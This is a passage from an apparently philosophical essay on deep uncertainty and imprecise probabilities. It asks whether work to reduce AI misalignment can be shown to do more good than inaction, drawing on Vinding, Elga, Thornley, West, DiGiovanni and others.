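Magnus Vinding proposes a more gradual measure in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026). One version divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' EV ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If inaction is worth exactly 0, a score above 1 means the work is better on every estimate, and a score below −1 means it is worse on every estimate. With all the factors varying freely, the work scores about 0.04. If we again let the change for Other go as low as −0.026, it scores −0.01. Vinding accepts that it is hard to say which act is better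 when the score is close to 0.

So this model gives little support to reducing AI misalignment even if we drop the maximality rule. Jesse Clifton, who judged the essay competition that Vinding entered, expects the same difficulty elsewhere. In comments in Aldred and Tremlett's *Results* (2026), he says the boundaries of our representors are so fuzzy in practice that we couldn't say whether one act is better than another even to some degree.

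### What would narrow the ranges?

If better evidence about alignment techniques ruled out the possibility that the work makes takeover more likely, that would remove only one of the three negative totals in DiGiovanni's examples. In the other two, the work already makes takeover less likely, so we would also need to know more about what replaces takeover and how good it would be.

Here is one set of narrower ranges that would settle the matter. Suppose the work lowers the chance of takeover and leaves the probability of Malevolent unchanged. Rogue is worth at most 0.5, Benevolent at least 0.8 and Other at least −0.2. If a share s of the probability taken from Rogue goes to Benevolent and the rest to Other, the work is better than inaction on every estimate as long as

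0.8 × s − 0.2 × (1 − s) > 0.5

which means that s has to be above 70%. This doesn't require precise forecasts. Someone could defend each limit separately, for example by studying whether companies respond to better safety techniques by racing harder, or whether people who join one research programme would otherwise have done something more useful.

The "Other" category is much harder to narrow. We can divide it into more specific futures, but as DiGiovanni points out, the number of categories grows exponentially. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 combinations, each of which needs a probability and a value.

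It is also unclear what we should learn from discovering a new possibility. DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, which might help misaligned AIs take over by winning them human sympathy. Someone who hadn't thought of this should presumably become less confident in the campaign. Whether they should also expect more bad surprises depends on how likely they were to notice this risk if most undiscovered considerations are bad, compared with if most are good, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate either likelihood.

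In his 2026 summary of the argument, DiGiovanni acknowledges that disagreements about how coarse our understanding is come partly from different intuitions, for instance about what past discoveries of backfire risks imply for the future. To get some evidence, he suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people have discovered such game-changing considerations at different rates, to see which methods still work as the discoveries become more frequent. If some methods worked well even where these discoveries were most frequent, we would have a reason to trust narrower ranges than his. If all the methods got steadily worse, his wide ranges would look more reasonable.

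## Can a best guess still settle the matter?

DiGiovanni's invented ranges average out slightly in favour of work on AI control, but a small change to one of them reverses the result. Someone might accept this and still argue that we should act on our best estimate, because doing nothing is also a choice and we have to act on some estimate. On this view, a person whose best guess is slightly positive should do the work, even though other people could reasonably guess differently.

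DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes someone deciding whether to campaign for a pause in AI development. A pause could give safety research time to catch up, but it could also come too early to help or hold back only the careful developers. If forced to guess, this person would say that a pause lowers the risk, but the guess feels arbitrary. DiGiovanni thinks they may suspend judgement about the total consequences and choose on other grounds, such as moral rules that don't depend on consequences. Having to choose doesn't give them a reason to believe that one option has better consequences.

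Defenders of best guesses reply that suspending judgement is irrational, or that it throws away information.

### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. Suppose someone offers you two bets on tomorrow's weather, one straight after the other:

- Bet A wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains.
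- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry.

You know about both bets in advance, learn nothing about the weather between them, and care only about money. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both makes no sense. Someone with a precise probability of rain never refuses both. If that probability is p, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 60%. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 40%. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions.

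Now let the probability of rain be imprecise, ranging from 10% to 80%:

| Choice | EV if the chance of rain is 10% | EV if it is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only Bet A | $12.50 | −$5 |
| Accept only Bet B | −$7.50 | $10 |
| Accept both | $5 | $5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

Each bet, taken by itself, is incomparable with refusing it, so the maximality rule seems to let you refuse Bet A, then refuse Bet B, and give up a guaranteed $5. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted this consequence, but Elga finds it absurd.

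Elga also rejects several ways around the problem. One is to bet as if the chance of rain were 45%, the midpoint of the range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth exactly $45 to you, and it would be strange for your evidence to determine an exact price when it can't determine an exact probability. Another is to say that refusing Bet A narrows your range to 60–80%, so that you then accept Bet B. By the same reasoning, though, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident that it will rain. A third is to plan to accept Bet B if you refuse Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B has the same payoffs whether or not anyone offered you Bet A first, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

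Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that these assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks the argument falls short. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the argument fails against one rule, choosing the option whose lowest EV is highest. Someone who follows this rule can foresee that if they accept Bet A, they will also accept Bet B, because a certain $5 is better than an EV that could be as low as −$5. If they refuse Bet A, they will also refuse Bet B, whose EV could be as low as −$7.50, and end up with nothing. So they accept both. However, the rule has the odd result that people should sometimes pay to avoid relevant information.

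Looking ahead may also help people who use the maximality rule. In a forum discussion of *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a commenter suggests accepting Bet A at the start, because this rules out refusing both bets.

Even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which precise probability to have, and he says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several. Two people with the same evidence could then have different precise estimates and rationally disagree about whether work against misalignment is better or worse than not doing it. Each would know what to do, but neither would have shown that the other was wrong. Someone who had not yet settled on an estimate would still have no reason to pick one over the other.

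### Money pumps and sealed boxes

A related argument uses a series of trades called a money pump. Suppose that saving 15 children and saving 10 are each incomparable with doing nothing, because their long-run effects are in dispute. A donor who has arranged to save 15 may swap this for doing nothing, and then swap doing nothing for saving 10. The maximality rule permits each swap, yet the donor ends up saving 10 children instead of 15, which is clearly worse.

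DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes "decision-tree separability", the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available. A donor who rejects this principle can refuse the second swap because they remember they could have saved 15. DiGiovanni finds the principle much less plausible than his own premise that an impartial preference must rest on better expected consequences. But the principle has some appeal. Elga relies on the same idea when he says Bet B is the same bet whether or not Bet A came first, and many people would call it a mistake to let a lost opportunity affect what they do next.

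Another objection, for which DiGiovanni cites Hare (2010) and Tarsney and colleagues (2025), is that incomparability violates plausible principles about deferring to a better-informed version of oneself. In one puzzle, two sealed boxes contain prizes that you can't compare, and a coin flip decided which prize went into which box. Someone then adds a dollar to the left box. That box now seems better, because it offers the same chances of the same prizes plus a dollar. But if you looked inside, you still couldn't compare the prizes, because a dollar isn't enough to make them comparable. So you know in advance that your better-informed self would not prefer the left box. You have to either ignore that self's view or turn down what looks like a free dollar. You would never face this choice if all prizes were comparable.

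DiGiovanni answers that principles of deference give us no information about the expected consequences of the acts themselves, so they can't justify an impartial preference for either. A competition essay, *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, disputes this by pointing out that his own premise is about what a better-informed evaluator would conclude, and that it allows us to reach this conclusion indirectly. That makes it harder for him to dismiss the principles as irrelevant. But they could show only that calling two acts incomparable has a drawback, not whether to rank work against misalignment above or below inaction.

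### Are our guesses better than chance?

If people can forecast better than chance, they may have a reason to trust one guess over its opposite. Gregory Lewis argues that forecasters who give precise probabilities on hard geopolitical questions beat chance, so our guesses about which actions do more good probably beat it too.

They would not have to be much better. Suppose one of two acts is better than the other by an amount V, and a person's guess about which is right 51% of the time. The expected gain from following the guess is

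0.51 × V − 0.49 × V = 0.02 × V,

which is enormous if V is.

*Should you go with your best guess?* replies that intuitions can also point systematically away from the truth. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that undergraduates forecast worse than "dart-throwing chimps", and other researchers have found systematic overconfidence in people's stock market predictions. DiGiovanni thinks we have some reasons to trust our intuitions about the far future and some reasons not to, and no way to weigh these against each other. He doesn't claim that these intuitions are worse than chance. If a person's guesses could be right anywhere from 48% to 53% of the time, the expected gain from following them runs from −0.04 × V to 0.06 × V, a range that again includes zero.

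He also doubts that forecasting records support the precision we would need, because he knows of no evidence that forecasters do better by using arbitrarily many decimal places. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion changes the probability of an AI catastrophe by a thousandth of a percentage point, which is far too small a difference for a forecaster's record to confirm.

However, we can know the direction of a small change in risk without knowing the total risk precisely. We know that a smoke alarm makes people less likely to die in a fire, even if we have only a vague idea of how likely a fire is, because we understand how alarms work and can compare houses with and without them. So a precise estimate of the total risk matters less than whether we understand alignment work well enough to tell if it raises or lowers that risk.

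Lewis and Carl Shulman also argue that people make better decisions when they use precise probabilities. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question. To find out which method does better on average, we have to decide which problems to include and how much weight to give each, which amounts to assuming a precise distribution. We could use past frequencies for weather forecasts, but we have no such record of decisions about the far future.

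Another defence of best guesses is that the effects we haven't thought of cancel out on average. DiGiovanni replies that they can't be exactly balanced, because discovering one new effect should change what we expect of the others. Robi Rahman, a commenter, called this great news because if we know which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act. But DiGiovanni meant that the information points in several directions and doesn't make the overall correction clear.

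### How imprecise can a reasonable estimate be?

We could accept imprecise estimates and still think that every reasonable one favours work to reduce AI misalignment. Greaves and MacAskill take this position about AI risk, doubting that the benefit could be as low as 0.001 lives per $100.

DiGiovanni replies that they understate how badly the work could backfire, and this objection is stronger than the small numbers suggest. On their restricted estimate, $100 saves 100 lives by slightly lowering the risk. If it instead raised the risk by a hundred-thousandth as much, it would lose 0.001 lives. So to defend a positive lower limit, they have to rule out every estimate on which the work does any net harm. A larger future doesn't help, because it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit. In their favour, people who set out to reduce a risk presumably succeed more often than they make it worse.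 But this is a general reason to expect a benefit, and it would have to be strong enough to rule out every reasonable estimate of net harm.

They also argue that unawareness is no more of a problem for precise EVs than ordinary uncertainty is, since in both cases we lack information and can still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are trading off. If we can't specify them, he thinks there is no well-defined EV to estimate.

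Some choices about the whole future do seem easy, which raises the question of where best guesses stop being justified. The short story *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) explores this with a railway line on which each station is a harder choice than the last. Assuming that human extinction is bad, the early choices include:

- not pressing a button that is certain to kill everyone;
- stopping a superintelligent AI from trying to wipe out humanity;
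- stopping a group of the world's best bioengineers from doing the same.

Much later stations include persuading the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously and, later still, building a community of people interested in AI safety.

Even the second choice could backfire, because if the AI tried and failed, the survivors might be better prepared for the next attack, just as small fires can protect a forest from larger ones. This possibility hardly matters if the AI would almost certainly succeed, but it matters more if the AI is weaker. One passenger leaves the train before it reaches any choice that people really face, although she can't say exactly where the border is. A commenter objected that the early choices are easy only because their descriptions already include the long-run consequences.

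To answer DiGiovanni with an example, a critic would have to find a real project that, like the early stations, has a large, direct effect on the risk and few ways for side effects to outweigh that effect. General community building looks like a poor candidate. A technical fix for a well-understood danger in a particular system would be a better one, though its effects on races between companies would still be uncertain.

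### Acts that are best on no estimate

In August 2026, an online forum for effective altruists held a competition for essays on DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 entries. The judges, Andreas Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw promise in the winning essays but said they had not significantly changed their minds. They did not award an additional prize of up to $50,000, which remains open. Their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument withstands criticism, because DiGiovanni was judging criticism of his own work, Clifton had worked with him on earlier versions and Mogensen had written *Maximal cluelessness*.

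Several essays accept imprecise credences and try to get verdicts from them anyway. One of the winners, by Thornley, does this by allowing people to choose at random. Suppose that the probability of some claim X could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, and compare these options by the number of lives they save:

| Option | EV if X has a probability of 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 100 if X is true | 30 | 50 | 70 |
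| Save 100 if X is false | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Save 40 for certain | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Flip a fair coin to choose between the two bets | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Saving 40 for certain is incomparable with each bet. But the coin flip has an expected value of 50 on every probability, so it is better than saving 40 for certain by the maximality rule itself.

Saving 40 is never the best of the original three options, since at least one of the bets is always worth 50 or more. Thornley generalises from this case using a mathematical result that, under standard conditions, any act that is best on no function in the representor is worse than some random mixture of the others. If any real acts are like this, DiGiovanni is wrong to say that impartial welfare never justifies preferring one act to another. Thornley recommends choosing an act that is uniquely best on at least one function.

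To find acts to exclude, Thornley proposed a test of "flanking variants". Reflection alone seems unlikely to convince anyone that donating $5 to Make-A-Wish is better than donating either $4.99 or $5.01, so Thornley concluded that some mixture must be better than giving $5. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow, because an act that is never better than its neighbours may still tie with them. In the example above, a sure 50 is never the single best option, but it ties with both bets when the probability of X is 50%, and no mixture is better than it. Thornley conceded that the test fails. To exclude an act, we would have to show that it is always worse than something else. Thornley still believes this is true of the $5 donation but admits it is much harder to check.

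Clifton also worried that people have so many possible policies that it may be impossible to tell which ones are not best on any function. He considered being best on one function very thin support for a policy. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company, for example, might be best on one function but terrible on another, on which it would be best to leave and campaign for a pause. He is reluctant to let such support override other plausible moral views. Thornley accepts that an act can be wrong by the standard of impartial consequences and still be permissible once we take those other views into account.

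Clifton still doubts the coin flip because, once the coin lands, you hold one of the two bets, and neither is better than a sure 40. You therefore prefer the flip beforehand but lose that preference whichever way the coin lands. Lederman studies a similar principle, Negative Dominance, which says that one lottery is preferable to another only if at least one of its outcomes is preferable to one of the other's. He shows that this principle conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, when preferences are incomplete across a wide enough range of options. Thornley likewise replies that rejecting the coin flip would require us to give up one of the principles behind the maximality rule, such as the principle that an act with higher EV under every function is better.

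Thornley's rule permits work to reduce misalignment if that is the best act on some reasonable function, and permits inaction if that is best on another. People who lean towards the work could follow their best guess without acting wrongly, but they could not criticise someone who leaned the other way.

Combining projects might achieve more than funding only one. Suppose technical research is worth 100 under one function and −60 under another, while a campaign for delay is worth −60 and 100. Neither is better than doing nothing. But if their effects are proportional to spending, putting half the money into each is worth 20 under both functions, so the combination is better than doing nothing. This only works if the projects go wrong under different assumptions and gain more than they lose. If both backfired by intensifying a race, for example, splitting the money wouldn't help.

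### Preferring by degrees

Vinding, another winner, thinks the maximality rule gives too much weight to a single function that disagrees with the rest. Suppose a group of beings will be tortured for life unless you act, and the expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all of the torture to adding a nanosecond to it. The rule does not rank acting above doing nothing. If slightly better evidence ruled out the added nanosecond, the rule would suddenly rank acting higher.

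His graded score (the gap between midpoints over the sum of half-widths) changes gradually instead. If A's range is −1 to 100 and B's is −100 to 1, A gets a score of

(49.5 + 49.5) ÷ (50.5 + 50.5) = 0.98,

which is close to a full preference, although the maximality rule may give no ranking at all. Small benefits also keep some weight. Saving ten children, with long-run effects anywhere between −20 billion and 20 billion lives, scores 10 ÷ 20 billion, or 0.0000000005, compared with doing nothing.

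Clifton objected that adding the same background to both acts can change which one the measure favours. Vinding worked through an example with four probability functions:

| | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 | Function 4 | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Background | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A with background | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
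| B with background | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Every range has a half-width of 1, so A is preferable to B by 0.5 without the background, and B is preferable to A by 0.5 with it. Adding the background doesn't change the difference between the acts under each function.

Vinding answers that this need not be a defect. If we should judge acts by the range of total value we can expect, it matters how the background combines with each act. He adds that neither act has higher expected value under every function, so the maximality rule doesn't rank them with or without the background. He also thinks a graded rule with some unappealing properties may still be better than a rule with the maximality rule's implications about torture.

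This answer seems to understate the objection for impartial altruists, because their background includes all the welfare in the universe that their choice doesn't affect. Suppose the background is worth −1,000 under function 1, 1,000 under function 4 and 0 under the others. A is then preferable by about 0.0005. If these two values fall under functions 2 and 3 instead, B is preferable by 0.0005. Whether to work against misalignment could then depend on our uncertainty about distant civilisations that the work would never affect.

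We can avoid this by taking the midpoint of the differences between two acts, a rule that Clifton suggests exploring. He notes that this rule can produce circular preferences. Say there are three functions, under which A is worth 1, 1 and −2, B is worth −1, 2 and −1, and C is always worth 0. A minus B is 2, −1 and −1, and the midpoint of that range is 0.5, so A is preferable to B. By the same method, B is preferable to C, and C is preferable to A. Clifton isn't sure that graded preferences have to avoid such circles. But someone who acted on them could keep paying to trade one act for the next, and this kind of money pump was one of the main complaints against incomparability.

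Someone with imprecise probabilities who bets by midpoints can also behave unlike any rational person with precise probabilities. Elga notes in his errata that the philosopher Sarah Moss found such a case.

In the model of AI control, the work's score of about 0.04 was too close to zero to settle which act is better, but Vinding thinks some broad strategies are better justified. He favours research to improve our estimates and building up money and people for later use, and tentatively suggests work to make future AI systems cooperative. He thinks the resources someone puts into a particular project against misalignment should be in proportion to how well they can justify it. On these numbers, the project would get few resources.

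### Thinking until the answer settles

Another competition essay, *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026), questions whether unawareness is a special problem. For example, you may know that people who give up beef eat more small animals, but not have worked out that a campaign against beef could therefore increase suffering. West argues that we can treat unawareness as this kind of unfinished thinking, and estimate how much thinking is left.

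Let v be your current estimate of how much better one act is than another, and let R be the expected total squared change in that estimate if you kept thinking forever. If you can't predict the direction of your own future changes of mind, the chance that reflection would eventually reverse your ranking is at most

1 ÷ (1 + v² ÷ R).

Suppose v is 10 lives. If you expect your estimate to move by about 10 lives in total, R is 100 and the chance of a reversal is at most 50%. If you expect it to move by about 5 lives, the chance is at most 20%, and for 1 life it is at most about 1%. You can estimate R from how much your view has changed so far, and stop thinking once the maximum chance of a reversal is low enough.

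Chess programs do something similar. Stockfish, the leading one, searches for longer if its choice of best move keeps changing, and plays the move once the choice has stayed the same for a while. This works in chess partly because the rules are known and only their consequences are left to discover. West expects it to work elsewhere because people tend to think first of the considerations they find most important. For example, someone choosing between two AI safety projects starts with how useful the results would be, and only much later considers which one a friend would find more exciting.

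A commenter objected that chess programs can rely on rules of thumb because their designers tuned them on huge numbers of similar games, but the future may not resemble anything we have seen. West replied that the formula doesn't assume such similarity, but agreed that the estimate of R depends on experience. The formula also requires a single starting value for v. If one reasonable function gives 10 and another gives −10, further thought might change neither value, so both would look stable by this test.

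West doesn't claim that the information we start with is good, and he accepts that the limit may not be small for someone who keeps discovering considerations that transform their estimate. He also thinks that in the most convincing cases of reversal, people lacked important facts at the time. Someone considering work against misalignment could use the method to show that they have thought enough about what they already know, and that it is reasonable to go with their best guess for now. But they would need new evidence to learn how a takeover would turn out or how AI companies will respond to better safety techniques.

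## Do common rules for acting under deep uncertainty rescue the case?

People who want to do as much good as possible often choose by rules that don't require a forecast of everything an act might cause. If one of these rules is sound and favours work to reduce misalignment, it could justify that work without precise probabilities. DiGiovanni has examined the most common rules and thinks none of them succeeds.

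### Do unknown considerations cancel out?

According to DiGiovanni, MacAskill and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argue that because we don't know whether the considerations nobody has thought of would count for or against work on misalignment, we should expect them to cancel out and decide by the ones we know. This is the same reasoning that seemed to work for the old lady crossing the road.

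In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, Tomasik (2013) recalls using the argument in 2005, when he told a friend that safer seat belts do good because they prevent injuries, while their unknown long-term effects cancel out. Eight years later, he imagined replying to his younger self that the people saved by seat belts will eat thousands of chickens and fish, which seems to make seat belts harmful. But safer cars also mean more driving and more parking lots, which leave less room for wild animals with short and painful lives, so perhaps seat belts are good after all. More driving also worsens climate change, which could make the world less stable. The verdict changes as he considers further effects.

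A defender of symmetry can reply that this is how learning works. If our evidence favours an act today and a discovery tomorrow counts against it, we should do it today and stop tomorrow. Changing our minds doesn't show we were wrong to treat the unknown considerations as balanced when we knew nothing about them.

DiGiovanni's objection is that a discovery also changes what we should expect from the considerations still undiscovered, and it is unclear in which direction. Suppose there are four unknown considerations about a project, each worth 1 or −1, and we are equally likely to come across any of them. We then discover one that is harmful:

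| What we believed at the start | Expected total of all four | Expected total of the other three after the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of harmful ones, from none to four, is equally likely | 0 | −1 |
| Exactly two are harmful | 0 | +1 |

The two beliefs are symmetrical at the start, but the same discovery makes a person who holds one pessimistic about the rest and a person who holds the other optimistic. We could restore the balance by giving the two beliefs equal weight, but DiGiovanni sees no reason to do that. So the reply that we should simply update works only for someone who already accepts best guesses about how to update.

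A better reply appears in *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session with DiGiovanni, among questions someone posted on behalf of the AI model Claude. The reply is that any reason to think the unknown considerations lean one way must be something we have already thought of, so we can weigh it with everything else we know. The remaining considerations should then be symmetrical, like the urn in which every coin biased towards heads has a counterpart biased towards tails. DiGiovanni answered that we can have general reasons to doubt this symmetry, such as a bias in how people find new ideas, without being able to name any of the considerations.

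The follow-up accepted this and asked whether these general reasons make our estimates uncertain without limit, or only by as much as the biases could plausibly matter. If there is a limit, the comparison might still be possible. In the example, the unknown considerations add between −1 and 1, so a known benefit of 2 would outweigh them. To apply this argument to misalignment, we would need both a limit on the unknown considerations and a known benefit that exceeds it.

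Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) point out in *Heuristics for clueless agents* that general symmetry would be a remarkable coincidence. They think the problem is usually that we can say too much about an act's possible effects, not too little. This is true of AI safety, where there are detailed arguments on both sides.

### Can we extrapolate from what we know?

Another approach treats the considerations we know of as a sample of all the relevant ones. If those we know of favour work on misalignment, the rest probably do too, even if the sample is imperfect. We may know that the sample is biased, but if we can't tell in which direction, we have no reason to expect the full set to count against this work.

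DiGiovanni replies that not knowing the direction of a bias is different from having grounds to treat it as zero. The unknown considerations also don't need to lean far in the opposite direction to reverse the verdict. Say the known ones favour the work by 1 and the unknown ones carry ten times as much weight. If c is how strongly the unknown ones favour the work, per unit of weight, the total is

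1 + 10 × c

which is negative if c is below −0.1. The rule can survive a biased sample, but only if we can rule out even a slight lean the other way. The smaller the unknown part, the easier this is.

Participants in *AMA* disagreed about how much remains unknown. One, who had been in effective altruism for years, thought its debates had become more precise since 2016 but had not changed much. This participant rejected DiGiovanni's example of early warnings about AI, which may have encouraged people to build it. They argued that people had misjudged a known danger rather than missed an unknown one, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom had named this kind of risk, an "attention hazard", in 2011. DiGiovanni answered that people may have known about the danger only in general terms, without seeing the specific ways it could happen.

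Another participant thought we couldn't learn much about the far future from a movement this young. They suggested looking back a thousand years, to the alchemists who discovered gunpowder while searching for eternal life. Both points seem reasonable, since a decade without major surprises is some evidence about the next decade but very little about the next million years.

We could also copy strategies that worked for people who knew much less than we do. Tomasik imagines an effective altruist in 1800 who knew nothing about modern economics, computing or most other relevant subjects. They would almost certainly not have guessed which specific issue would matter most centuries later, but they might have guessed that peace, philosophical reflection, cooperative institutions and wisdom would be valuable. Tomasik thinks these may still be among the best things to promote.

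DiGiovanni agrees that this is evidence but considers it weak, because human welfare since 1800 has depended mostly on familiar social and economic forces, while total welfare over the next billion years may depend on how superintelligent AI settles space. Even the record so far looks worse if we include farmed animals, since stable and prosperous societies created factory farming. How good the record looks also depends on the goal. Philosophical reflection worked well for improving human lives, but an altruist who wanted to save immortal souls would consider its results disastrous.

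Following one weak piece of evidence would make sense if the other considerations balanced exactly, but if they are incomparable, the evidence is only a mild sweetening, an improvement too small to make one option better than the other. To give it more influence, we need either narrower estimates or a rule such as Vinding's graded preferences, on which every bit of evidence has some weight.

Even if we accept the lesson of 1800, it supports agreements between AI developers and careful public debate more clearly than it supports work on a particular training technique. Tomasik wants ethical and social understanding to advance faster than technical knowledge. In 2008 he asked people at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation now called MIRI, about their projects, and found nothing that seemed even ten times better than similar academic work. He later ranked its work among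 the best being done, but still didn't consider it astronomically more valuable than other work that makes humanity wiser.

### Are simple arguments safer?

Christiano's *Beware brittle arguments* (2013) defends trends such as economic growth against complicated arguments that they do harm. These arguments usually fail if any one of several uncertain claims is false, whereas the general case for progress doesn't depend on such a detailed picture of the future.

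One simple argument for work on misalignment is that AI is less dangerous if it does what people intend. The objection that this work speeds up AI development is more complicated, because it requires four claims to be true: the work makes AI more useful, the extra revenue pays for faster development, faster development leaves people less prepared, and being less prepared makes takeover more likely. If each claim has a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 6%.

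DiGiovanni accepts that longer chains are less likely, but replies that there may be many more of them. Suppose each effect could lead to three others, each with a 50% chance. An act then has three possible effects one step away, and we should expect 1.5 of them to happen. Five steps away it has 243, and we should expect about 7.6. Distant effects become less important overall only if each effect can lead to fewer than two others on average, or if those effects are much smaller. Someone could argue instead that the distant effects largely cancel out, but then the rule depends on symmetry again.

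The longtermist case for the work isn't simple either. Highly capable AI has to arrive, have bad goals, take over and stay in control, the resulting future has to be worse, and the work has to help prevent it. If each of these six steps has a 70% chance, the case has about a 12% chance of holding. But nearly anything looks unlikely if we split one route to it into enough steps and ignore the other routes. Counting steps is therefore a poor way to choose between the two sides, although it would probably favour bednets if we did it consistently.

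Thorstad and Mogensen give a different reason for using simple rules, or heuristics, which comes from statistics. Suppose you want to predict how many miles a car will last. Its make and model are useful, but if you also include the weight of its driver, your predictions may get worse, because the model starts to fit accidental patterns in the data. A model's expected error is

irreducible error + bias² + variance

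where bias is its tendency to be wrong in a particular direction and variance is how much its predictions change with the data used to build it. Ignoring the irreducible part, a simple model with a bias of 2 and a variance of 1 has an error of 5. A complex one with a bias of 1 and a variance of 6 has an error of 7, so the simple model does better.

In *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, DiGiovanni replies that this trade-off doesn't matter if the models leave out what is most important. If both models miss something that gives them a bias of 10, the simple model's error is 101 and the other's is 106, so the simple one is slightly better but both are very inaccurate. His normative premise also implies that following a sensible rule is not enough to justify an impartial preference.

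Thorstad and Mogensen don't claim that simple rules can settle large decisions about the far future. They mainly want to show how people can make ordinary decisions rationally without knowing which option is best. They compare three cases:

- Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should choose quickly and think only about the short term.
- Someone with $500 to donate should let a larger organisation decide if possible, and otherwise compare a few options using rough models.
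- Someone with $1 billion should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of the long-term effects of projects aimed at the far future.

A foundation choosing whether to fund work on misalignment is closest to the last case, so it can't use their argument to avoid the difficult estimates. A small donor could reasonably follow a trusted organisation's advice, but that wouldn't show that the organisation was right.

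### Does a near-term lock-in leave less to forecast?

If AI locks in the course of the future within a few decades, we may not have to predict centuries of politics and technology. We may only need to know whether our work makes a better lock-in more likely. Tarsney's model of persistence also requires the work to make a lasting difference. DiGiovanni considers influencing lock-in one of the strongest approaches in theory, because it addresses both outcome robustness and implementation robustness.

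The strategy removes some kinds of uncertainty but not others:

| What we don't know | How an early lock-in helps |
|---|---|
| How the work's side effects would change history over many centuries | They matter much less, since they can no longer change who is in control |
| Whether the work makes takeover less likely | We need to forecast a shorter period, and can test some of the techniques |
| Whether a lock-in will happen soon, and how long it would last | It doesn't help, because the strategy assumes an answer |
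| Which future would replace a takeover | It helps a little, since there are fewer steps to predict |
| How much welfare each future would contain | It hardly helps |

The last row is a problem because the decisive event may happen soon while most of its consequences are far in the future. We might correctly predict that humans will control AI in 2040 and still have no idea whether they will use it to create happy minds or miserable ones.

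DiGiovanni gives an example in which nearly everything goes well and the answer can still be unclear. A project moves 10 percentage points of probability from takeover to benevolent humans and one point from takeover to malevolent humans. Benevolent humans would do better than the AIs, and malevolent humans worse. If b, r and m are the values of the benevolent, AI-run and malevolent futures, the project changes expected value by

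0.1 × (b − r) + 0.01 × (m − r)

Suppose the benevolent future (b) is 1 unit better than the AI-run one (r). If the malevolent future (m) is 5 units worse than r, the total is +0.05. If it is 20 units worse, the total is −0.1. The project does harm whenever the gap between r and m is more than ten times the gap between b and r. Under the maximality rule, someone who can't rule this out can't rank the project above doing nothing.

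The best answer is to choose work with fewer side effects of this kind. Techniques that make AI harder to misuse, or rules that stop one group from controlling it, might avoid making the malevolent future more likely. If so, the second term disappears, and the project is good when b is above r. An early lock-in makes the search for such projects more realistic, because we can study how AI companies and governments behave now. But we would also have to check that the project doesn't make another lock-in more likely, such as one that follows a war, and still need a reason to think that b is above r.

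### Should we leave the decision to our successors?

Tomasik argues that we should mostly leave the hardest questions to future people and help them find good answers, which is called capacity-building. His example is Socrates, who couldn't have found out whether the Higgs boson exists but could have encouraged people to think. DiGiovanni divides capacity-building into "high-footprint" strategies, such as building a movement or gaining influence over AI companies, and "low-footprint" ones, such as saving money and doing research but sharing it selectively.

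High-footprint capacity-building is often work on misalignment, and it has the same problems. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI bought a seat on the board, but nobody can say whether the world is safer as a result. DiGiovanni gives the example of helping the United States win a race to build AI. This might give liberal democratic values more influence, but it might also increase the risk of misalignment enough to outweigh the benefit.

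Low-footprint strategies look safer. Suppose a project will turn out to be worth either 10 or −10, and every probability from 40% to 60% that it is good seems reasonable. If we carry it out now, its EV is between −2 and 2. Now suppose that five years of research would tell us which it is, and that there is a 59% chance that the project will still be possible by then. (This is the chance that a lock-in hasn't happened if its probability is 10% each year.) We would go ahead only if the project was good, so waiting is worth between

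0.59 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.4

and

0.59 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.5

Waiting is better than either acting now or doing nothing on all of these estimates. This gives some support to Vinding's view that unawareness favours capacity-building. In his exchange with DiGiovanni, he argued that much of the value of capacity-building comes from letting people act on considerations they haven't discovered yet, so the more we are missing, the more useful it may be. He also observed that past discoveries have more often reversed the case for specific, large-scale projects than for saving and research. Research also produced those discoveries, so each is partly evidence that research works.

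DiGiovanni objected that saving and research have large unintended effects too, including effects on lock-in. If you save money, others may copy you and fail to fund something urgent that would have done a lot of good. If you study one kind of project, you may later choose it over a better one. Suppose such effects could be worth anything from −5 to 5. The value of waiting then ranges from −2.6 to 8.5, and waiting is incomparable with doing nothing.

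Vinding agreed that the unintended effects could be large, but he thought they should weaken our preference rather than eliminate it. He suggested comparing the best-supported strategy with the one that looks worst, since the difference between them may be big enough to see despite the uncertainty. DiGiovanni, like Clifton, doubted that we understand enough to justify even a weaker preference. Thorstad and Mogensen likewise think we are as clueless about the effects of gathering evidence as about those of most other acts.

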